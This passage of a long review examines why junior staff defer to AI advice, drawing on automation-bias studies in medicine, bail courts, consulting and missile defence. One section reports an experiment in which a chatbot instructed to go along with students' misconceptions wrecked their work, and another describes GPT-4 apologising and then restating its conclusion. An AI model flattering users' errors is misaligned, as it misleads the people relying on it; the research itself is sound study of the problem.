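*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. So explanations do not always make wrong advice more persuasive. People failed to override most of the wrong advice even when it came without an explanation, and eloquent explanations cannot account for those failures.

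### Correct first answers that AI overturned

The participants in most of these experiments were students or members of the public, who had no professional knowledge against which to check the machine's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology. Most were senior. Twenty-five were qualified pathologists, two were residents, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then assessed the same images again at least two weeks later, this time with estimates from an AI system. The researchers used a real system and did not invent its errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

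The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, the participant's first answer was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the participant's second answer was wrong too. In another 29, correct advice led the participant to fix a wrong first answer. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the average estimate moved closer to the truth.

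The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including many in which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong to begin with. When a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, they must have switched to the wrong answer more than 7% of the time. But nobody assessed the images a second time without the AI, and visual estimates of this kind vary a good deal, so some people might have crossed the 25% line anyway.

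Even so, the participants do not seem to have been overawed by the AI. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, which is close to averaging the two, as one might with a colleague's estimate. But they moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was right or wrong, and they became more confident with its help. The screen showed them example images and marked the cells the system had detected, which might have made it look more authoritative. Everybody saw the same screen, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether it did.

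### Inattention as a rival explanation

The students in Skitka's simulator underestimated the aid but followed it anyway. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated about 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. If they had been in awe of the aid, they should have overestimated it, so their behavior looks more like a failure to check the gauges than too much faith in the machine.

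Skitka tested this view with three imagined emergencies. In one, 70 students pictured themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the case, each of which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Other students' answers about emergencies in a car and a nuclear power station were nearly as balanced.

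Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably acted before checking the gauges, rather than weighing them against the computer and dismissing them. This inference is reasonable, but the scenarios don't fairly test the effect of apparent sophistication, because they gave the exact reliability of each source. At work, junior staff usually have to guess how reliable a system is, and an impressive appearance could distort the guess.

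The scenarios also showed a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the nuclear case, students tended to follow whichever source, the computer or the gauges, indicated that the reactor should be shut down. When the aid in the simulator was wrong, it usually recommended an action, and the false fire message also called for one. Some errors that look like obedience to a machine may therefore come from a feeling that acting is safer.

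Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) developed the fullest version of the attention explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People with several things to watch move their attention away from whatever the automation is handling. They then miss problems it doesn't flag, and follow its advice without looking at contrary evidence, or look at that evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as beginners, which fits the pilots and the false fire message. Rosbach and colleagues provide some support from medicine. Their participants relied on the AI more in the half of assisted judgements that had a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct answers in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

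Belief in the machine still seems to matter. In the simulator, students who thought that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring, made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it often gave bad instructions made fewer. (Skitka's text reports the opposite for this last result, but her table shows a negative correlation between errors and the number of failures students estimated.) The direction of cause is uncertain, because students who checked the gauges often would both avoid errors and notice the aid's mistakes. But trust probably has some effect on checking, since few people keep watching a colleague they consider infallible. People may defer to an impressive machine mainly because they think they don't need to check it.

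The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also points to both causes. It concludes that early evidence links reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking and to automation bias. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Someone may have a favourable attitude because AI has worked well for them, though, rather than because they think it too advanced to question.

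### Whether juniors are more impressed

If this view explains why junior staff in particular defer, the machine's advanced appearance must impress them more than it impresses their seniors. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving junior and senior staff in one workplace the same AI advice in both a plain form and an impressive one.

The label experiments come closest to testing this view. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for a living. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from "an algorithm" than to advice labelled as coming from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The label therefore had more effect on the less expert group, but that group was the general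 public, not junior staff. The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men. Youth alone does not seem to explain reliance on the algorithm, because older people relied on it as much as younger ones in the weight-guessing experiment.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) compared levels of training more directly in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant statements about the brain to some of them. The additions made bad explanations more satisfying to people with no training in neuroscience and to students on an introductory course, but not to experts. The view depends on such a difference between novices and experts, although the explanations in this study did not come from a machine and the groups differed in knowledge, not rank.

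In the pathology experiment, too, people with more experience relied less on the AI, but the group included only two residents, so it provides little evidence about juniors. The experiment also can't separate being impressed by a system from lacking the knowledge to judge it. Eriksson's equation and Weisberg's brain facts swayed people who couldn't tell that they were irrelevant. If AI recommendations impress juniors for the same reason, their apparent awe may largely be a lack of knowledge.

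## The view that juniors defer because they know less, often rightly

Juniors may defer to an AI simply because they know too little to judge its recommendations. A beginner who reads scans badly has no good way to tell when an AI has misread one. If the AI is usually right, a beginner who follows it will make fewer mistakes than one who doesn't. In that case, some deference that looks like timidity or awe is reasonable, and an employer can't rely on juniors to catch the AI's errors.

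### Beginners who received wrong advice

Radiology provides some of the best tests, because researchers can compare people with different amounts of practice on images whose correct reading they know. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, though the researchers controlled it. The rating was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

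According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 11 of the radiologists had read mammograms for about five months on average, 11 for about 13 months, and five for almost 11 years. When the advice was correct, the three groups did about equally well, with 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of their ratings correct. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

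Beginners with five months of practice are unlikely to read mammograms almost as well as veterans with 11 years. They probably matched the veterans by copying the AI's correct answers, and copied its wrong answers too. They rated their own ability at a median of 2 out of 10, and the AI's accuracy at 9.

Even in this experiment, the beginners might have done better by deferring more. Over the 40 mammograms with mixed advice, the reported rates work out at about 62% correct for the beginners and 71% for the veterans, and anyone who had copied the AI every time would have scored 70%. But this AI was a poor one, wrong on 12 of the 40 images. The radiologists never rated the images without AI, so we don't know how many of those 12 the beginners would have got right alone.

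Lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation, because the veterans also got more than half of those images wrong. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said this surprised him. Part of the reason may be that radiologists can't use their skill on images they don't examine closely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also spent less time on those cases.

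Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything wrong. Participants answered first unaided, again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and again after seeing its yes-or-no diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3 points (from 68.6% to 64.3%). Students also reported changing their minds after the AI's diagnosis more often, in 32.7% of cases compared with 19.3% for the qualified radiographers.

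This AI deserved little deference, because it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations and gave one of its wrong diagnoses with 99.3% confidence. But its advice still raised the students' overall accuracy from 49.9% to 54.3%. Before that they had done no better than chance, so they had little judgement of their own to give up. The radiographers gained more from the same poor advice, going from 57.4% to 64.9%. The difference was largest for X-rays that showed a problem, where the radiographers' accuracy rose by about 16 points and the students' fell by about 3. These comparisons are rough, because each person saw only three examinations and many used their phones. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

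Training made a bigger difference in an experiment with radiology residents. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or badly wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

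The early residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of readings when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents' rate hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The effect was most worrying for cancers, where a misleadingly low estimate cut the early residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%. Everyone answered anonymously online, and both groups were trainees, so fear of a superior probably doesn't explain the gap.

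One result is harder to explain by ignorance. Residents classified the case correctly in 93 of the 150 readings where the AI's estimate was wrong. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they still chose the management that fitted the AI's mistake, although they had apparently understood the findings. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as handing over responsibility for the decision. But some residents may know how to classify a lesion without knowing what to do about it, and nobody recorded what they would have chosen without the AI.

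The paper contrasts this 19.4% with 4.3% for the reverse case, in which residents misclassified the lesion but managed it correctly. The 4.3% does not fit the paper's totals, which imply at least 26 such readings out of 150, or 17%. So the residents may not have been especially likely to defer when choosing the treatment.

### The odds when a junior and the AI disagree

Some simple arithmetic shows when deference makes sense. Suppose that a question has a yes-or-no answer, and that the AI is right 90% of the time, a junior 70% and a senior 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a case the AI gets wrong is no harder than usual for the person. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

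a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

where a is the AI's accuracy and p is the person's. For the junior, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. For the senior, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A junior who sides with the AI in every disagreement will be right about four times in five, while a senior who does the same will be wrong about two times in three. If errors are independent, the better bet is always whichever of the two is more accurate overall.

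However, in 7 cases out of every 100 the junior is right and the AI is wrong. If the junior always defers without a word, the final answers are right 90% of the time and nobody learns of those seven correct doubts. Suppose instead that the junior reports every disagreement and the senior settles it. The junior and the AI agree on 66 cases, of which 63 are right. The senior judges the other 34 and gets about 32 of them right. That makes about 95 correct answers in 100, as many as if the senior had judged every case, for about a third of the work. (This is optimistic, because disputed cases are probably harder than average for the senior too.)

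A junior can therefore act on the AI's answer because it is more likely to be right, and still tell someone that they had reached a different one. Staying silent wastes that information, even when deferring is sensible. But speaking up only helps if the junior has formed a view and someone has time to hear it.

The 70% figure is also an average, and a junior may be far more reliable on a particular case. Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had seen a dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol did not account for. If a junior has a reason that good, and would be right 95% of the time in such cases, there is a 68% chance that the junior rather than the machine is right, the same as for the senior. Juniors who know they are usually less accurate than the machine can still be right to resist it when they have seen something it does not take into account.

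### Experts who ignore good advice

Experts can also defer too little, as the national security professionals in the forecasting experiment did. Most people discount advice to some degree. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would generally have made them more accurate.

Judges can also lose accuracy by overriding an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. For 90% of the judges, the overrides were less accurate than the recommendations they replaced. The other 10% improved on the algorithm, so the right to override had some value.

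*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, much higher than the physicians who had access to it.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

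The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own information. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and reduced the accuracy of those who were confident. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy, so they had something to contribute. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction, unless people learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information better.

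None of these studies is specifically about juniors, but they make juniors' deference look more reasonable. Many trained professionals would be more accurate if they deferred more, and beginners usually have even less reason to prefer their own judgement.

### Errors that people and AI share

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. A poor image can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, and so can a disease that looks like something harmless.

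Suppose the AI is still right 90% of the time and the junior 70%, but both are wrong in 8 cases out of 100 instead of 3. The table compares this case with the earlier one, which assumed independent errors.

| Out of 100 cases | Junior and AI, independent errors | Junior and AI, shared errors | Senior and AI, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 | 85.5 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 22 | 4.5 |
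| Only the person right | 7 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 79% | 92% | 32% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring, because the AI is now right in 92% of disagreements. But they also make the junior a much weaker check, catching only two of the AI's ten errors instead of seven. When the junior and the AI agree, they are right 89% of the time, down from 95%. If the senior settles every disagreement, the final answers are right about 91% of the time, barely better than the AI alone. A manager who counts the junior's agreement as an independent second opinion will think the process is much safer than it is.

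Shared errors make deferring less wise for a senior who is more accurate than the AI. Suppose that in 100 cases both are wrong in 4, only the senior is right in 6, and only the AI is right in 1. The AI is then right in just 1 of their 7 disagreements, or 14%.

A chatbot that flatters its user is an extreme case of this problem, because the user's mistakes cause the chatbot's. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning to improve two models, each with four deliberate faults in its training code or data. Each student used one chatbot that the researchers had instructed to go along with users' misconceptions and another that tended to correct them. Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the flattering one, a result statistically indistinguishable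 from no improvement.

The students brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar extent, but they spent more of their time on unhelpful advice with the flattering one. One student spent several turns trying to fix irrelevant code that it had supplied, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". That would be reasonable if its advice were independent of the student's ideas, but here the advice reflected the student's own mistake.

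Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. Some who did worse with the flattering one blamed the quality of their own questions. The experiment included no experts, so it cannot show that experience would have protected them, although one student remarked that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field one knows well. Lack of knowledge did not always lead to deference. Another student rejected a correct warning from the more candid chatbot and later rated that chatbot unreliable because of the warning.

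### What better AI changes

Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, which outscored the physicians in the trial that Sánchez describes. If the AI in the calculation were right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent of the junior's and the senior's, it would be right in about 95% of its disagreements with the junior and 72% of those with the senior. The senior should then usually defer too.

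Better AI would also make juniors' objections less valuable. The junior would still disagree with the AI in about 31 cases out of 100 but would be right in only one or two of them. A supervisor would have to hear roughly 22 objections to find a correct one, compared with about five when the AI is right 90% of the time. The supervisor might reasonably stop listening, or the junior stop objecting after being wrong 20 times in a row.

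This applies only where the AI is that accurate at the task, and the accuracy of systems in use varies a great deal. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. But when outside researchers tested a sepsis model that hospitals were already using, it scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The sepsis model would badly mislead a nurse who had learned to trust AI from the screening system.

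Deferring may also stop juniors from learning. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which physicians found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall, and it tested skills that the physicians already had rather than skills they were still learning. But a junior who always takes the AI's answer gets less practice at reaching their own. Following the AI may therefore be best for the current patient and still delay the junior in learning to catch its mistakes.

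### Knowing when to trust the system

Juniors can judge well whether to defer only if they know roughly how accurate the AI is. The students in Rainey's experiment rated their trust in AI at 4.1 out of 5 before they had seen any of its output. After working with a system that was right on only 57% of the examinations, they still rated their trust at 3.4. Each student had seen just three examinations and did not know the correct diagnoses, so they had little evidence of how accurate the system was.

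A study of junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group casts doubt on many employers' assumption that juniors understand AI better than their seniors do because they are younger and use it more. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, researchers interviewed 78 consultants in July and August 2023. The consultants had one or two years' experience and had just used GPT-4 to solve a business problem for a fictional clothing company. The researchers asked them what difficulties their use of AI might cause with their managers, and how to deal with those difficulties.

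The consultants' advice often differed from that of AI experts. To deal with inaccurate output, the consultants suggested training people to check it, while experts preferred to choose tasks where errors would be tolerable or to use models that link to their sources. The consultants also proposed that managers review their prompts and the responses. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, told the Society for Human Resource Management (*Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*) that experts would find this unrealistic because of the amount of reading involved.

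Kellogg said that people who learn to use AI on their own tend to overestimate its accuracy. When the consultants challenged GPT-4 about what an interview in the case materials had said, it would produce an apology, a concession, and then five more reasons for the same conclusion. The consultants found this persuasive. But they also underestimated the AI by thinking it unsuitable for work that depended on a company's particular circumstances, although experts already knew how to give it that information. Someone who doesn't know a tool's strengths and weaknesses can trust it too much for one task and too little for another.

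The interviews are weaker evidence about deference than the radiology experiments. They recorded what the consultants recommended, not how often they accepted a wrong answer, and the comparison was with AI experts rather than senior consultants. Kellogg thought teaching people to take responsibility for their work was less effective than changing the system, but not wrong. General knowledge of AI may not be enough to protect people, since Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

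The consultants' position in the firm may also explain some of their advice. They worked on projects under a manager and had no power to choose another model or make demands of its developer, so they suggested changes to how a project team works. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, another of the researchers, pointed out that the consultants did not have the same accountability as their managers, which made it tempting to use a tool that nobody could fully explain.

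## The view that rules, penalties and divided work make deference the safe choice

A junior employee can notice a mistake, trust her own judgement and feel at ease with her boss, and still follow the AI's recommendation because doing so is safer for her. Unlike the other three explanations, which attribute deference to the employee, this one attributes it to what the employer's rules require, whom the employer blames when something goes wrong, and how it divides the work.

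*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises one such case, which Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described to the Wall Street Journal. An alert flagged one of her patients as having sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. But she said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any patient the system flagged. To override the alert, she would have needed a physician's approval, and she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test came back negative. The blood draw cost him money and exposed him to a risk of infection.

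Beebe went along with the alert even though, by her account, she had noticed the problem and did not doubt her own reading of it, so neither ignorance nor awe explains her deference. Rank explains it only partly, because she needed a physician's permission but no physician had told her to draw the blood, and she said she risked a disciplinary process.

The hospital disputed her description of the rules. It told the Journal that protocols such as taking blood after an alert were "recommended but not required", and that a nurse who felt strongly that one made no sense should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician. It said nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". Both sides may be sincere, but a nurse acts on what she believes the rules to be. Even on the hospital's version, following the alert saves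 her from having to find a physician and be confident that nobody will later call her decision a blatant breach of those standards.

Other nurses report similar limits. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' best interests. Only 17% of that group said they were free to override the AI. Their answers reflect what they believe the rules are, which may differ from the written policy, as it did at UC Davis.

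### The price of being wrong alone

Some arithmetic shows how a penalty can change a sensible person's decision. Suppose that wrongly overriding an alert does an amount of harm L, and wrongly following it does an amount F. A nurse who thinks the alert is wrong with probability p will do less harm on average by overriding it if:

p > L / (L + F)

If a wrong override is four times as harmful to the patient as needless compliance, she should override whenever she is more than 80% sure the alert is wrong. Now suppose she would also be punished for a wrong override, and she weighs that punishment at 15 times the harm of needless compliance. L rises from 4 to 19, so she will want to be 95% sure. If she is only 90% sure, overriding the alert would be better for the patient, but she would follow it to protect herself.

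The same formula suggests that the UC Davis protocol was defensible. Untreated sepsis can kill, and a needless blood test usually does little harm, so even a nurse with nothing to fear from refusing should probably take the blood unless she is almost certain the patient doesn't have sepsis. The negative result shows that the alert was wrong about this patient, but even a good protocol will produce many negative tests.

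McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a general model on this idea. They treat a recommendation as both a source of information and a default, with a penalty for departing from it. Their examples are a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from recommended procedures and a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment.

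Real court decisions provide some evidence for this view. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the "reputational cover" the recommendation gave judges. If a released defendant is rearrested for a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm had recommended release. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since some judges may just have found the recommendation convincing.

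Judges are not junior and have no superior in the courtroom. If they want protection from blame, the wish for it does not come from low rank, although junior staff with no reputation to fall back on may want it more. Having that protection made judges more willing to release people, which is the decision that can lead to bad publicity.

### Managers who punish good overrides

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, tested in a laboratory whether managers penalise people for overriding AI recommendations. Decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. The researchers varied whether managers could see all the recommendations, one of them or none.

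According to the researchers' press release on ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who had not followed the AI's advice, even when this led to a better result. Decision-makers began following the AI even when they had better information themselves, and the quality of decisions fell. Gaskell reports in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that managers were especially likely to impose the penalty when the decision turned out badly.

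The press release omits the number of participants and the size of the bonus cut, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its strength. Its statement that the results reveal over-reliance on AI "in many organisations" goes beyond what a laboratory experiment can show. The researchers are revising the paper for a journal, and Frankfurt School's staff profile *Mirko Kremer* lists it as *Managerial Blame and Defensive Adherence* (2026). Defensive adherence is a useful name for the behaviour Beebe described, in which people follow a system to avoid blame and not because they believe it.

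The managers may have had a reason for what they did, because a manager often can't see what an employee knew at the time. An override based on good private information then looks much like one based on overconfidence. The researchers seem to agree that this is part of the problem, since they recommend giving managers better ways to assess the reasons for an override.

A manager's power to cut someone's pay is a form of rank, so this experiment does not fully separate penalties from rank. The two explanations still lead to different remedies, because teaching juniors to speak up will not stop them from losing a bonus for it, while a fairer bonus scheme would help even those who are timid.

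Concern about what the boss thinks can also make people override too much. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) models workers who make forecasts using their own information and an algorithm's. Less skilled workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while highly skilled workers should sometimes override it. Overriding therefore looks like a sign of skill, so less skilled workers override when they shouldn't to seem skilled. The result is theoretical, but it limits how far we can generalize from the laboratory experiment to employers. Juniors will tend to defer too much at a firm that treats overrides as reckless, but an ambitious trainee may override too much at one that admires independent thinkers.

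### Work divided so that nobody examines the calculation

Penalties matter only to someone who already doubts a recommendation. An employer can also divide the work in a way that makes such doubts unlikely.

For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), Callen Anthony spent two years observing four investment-bank groups that used software to analyse financial data. In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In others, the juniors also interpreted the results, and the seniors gave feedback on their reasoning and choices.

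When groups split the work by rank, both juniors and seniors took the algorithms for granted and did not understand them, which Anthony calls black boxing. When groups shared the interpretation, bankers were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect the results. All the groups had ways of confirming that an analysis was trustworthy, but people could go through those steps without understanding the calculation. For example, a senior banker might see that a company's valuation looks reasonable without knowing the assumptions behind it, so a wrong but plausible figure would get through.

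Nobody in such a group has to suppress an objection. Juniors produce the analysis and seniors interpret it, so each can reasonably believe that the other has dealt with anything odd. Seniority did not protect the senior bankers, though they presumably knew much more about finance. The arrangement also limited what the juniors learned, which affected their careers. Lack of knowledge can therefore result from how an employer divides the work, as well as being a separate cause of deference.

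The study covered only one bank, whose tools were not necessarily AI. The groups had settled into their own ways of working, so something else about them may have led to both the division of labour and the black boxing. But they shared an employer, which rules out many of the differences that would confuse a comparison between banks.

Status may also affect who questions a tool. In an earlier theoretical paper, *To Question or Accept?* (2018), Anthony argued that status differences influence how knowledge workers respond to new analytical technologies. In the groups that split the work, the people with enough status to challenge the software did not use it every day.

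Some employers go further and take the decision away from staff. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied three workplaces where higher management had introduced AI to make decisions that experts used to make. The AI approved or refused loans at a large German bank, selected seeds at a biotechnology company, and chose job candidates at a consumer goods firm. The experts could not easily overrule these decisions but still had to present them to the people affected, such as customers who were refused a loan. The loan consultants had a single page of rules that approximated the reasons for a refusal.

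These outputs are decisions, not recommendations, and the experts were not junior. But the study shows that when an employer removed experts' right to overrule the AI, they used their expertise to explain its decisions instead. Those who learned what their clients needed and adapted their explanations got more acceptance for the decisions and strengthened their own authority. Those who didn't left clients with decisions they could neither understand nor endorse. A customer who has been wrongly refused a loan may be the last person who could catch the error, and a consultant who explains the refusal well makes the customer less likely to object.

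### An AI employee on the organisation chart

An employer can also make deference feel safe by giving staff something else to blame. Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart.

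The researchers then ran an experiment in which each participant had 20 minutes to review five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, that contained deliberate errors. One group read that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. The documents were the same for everyone. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass reports that the experiment produced 813 reliable responses.

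The label made no statistically significant difference across all participants, but it did among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. In that subgroup, those who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught about 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the latest version of the paper, from July 2026, keeps this figure. A draft from March puts the difference at 7 percentage points, which works out at roughly 37% of errors caught instead of 44%.

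In the March draft, the same managers were also 44% more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents. They assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. So confidence in the work doesn't seem to be why they checked less. Wiles told HRD that they were "kicking it down the road". One manager in the study described how people at work talked about the errors of an AI agent named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Nobody can discipline an AI agent or cut its bonus, so staff lose nothing by blaming it.

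The result should be treated with caution because it comes from a subgroup in an experiment with no average effect. If 23% of the 813 responses came from managers with AI on the chart, the subgroup had fewer than 190 people, divided among three groups. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they didn't control which firms had AI on their charts. Those firms were more often large, or in technology or finance, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI. Any of these differences might explain why the label affected only those managers.

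The participants were also managers, and the experiment presented ALEX-3 as their subordinate. Junior employees, by contrast, often receive recommendations from a system that seems to represent their superiors. The experiment doesn't show whether the shift in responsibility would be larger for juniors, because they have less say over which agents the firm appoints, or smaller, because they expect to take the blame anyway.

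### Patriot and AEGIS

Two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, show how similar machines can end up with different amounts of authority. Both are older automated weapons, in use since the 1980s, that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists their functions side by side, and they are nearly identical. Operators can identify a target themselves, let the system identify it but decide whether to fire, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

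Army guidance from 2002 instructed Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews grounds to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

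In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so the human operator who confirmed the wrong target had the formal power to refuse. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

In the Navy, by contrast, several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a target on AEGIS, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual put the responsibility on the people on watch. It warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might not be working properly, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

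An AEGIS crew still made a worse mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Deferring to the system would have saved the passengers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under stress. But the manual they quote appeared three years later, so it isn't evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. It also didn't recommend caution in every case. If time was short and a contact did not identify itself correctly, the crew had to assume that it was an enemy.

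The comparison supports the view that doctrine and training influence how much operators defer. It does not measure the size of that influence, because the two services fight in different places against different threats, and there are too few disasters to calculate an error rate for either. It also covers whole services, so it cannot show whether junior operators deferred more than senior ones.

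### Errors too rare to be worth looking for

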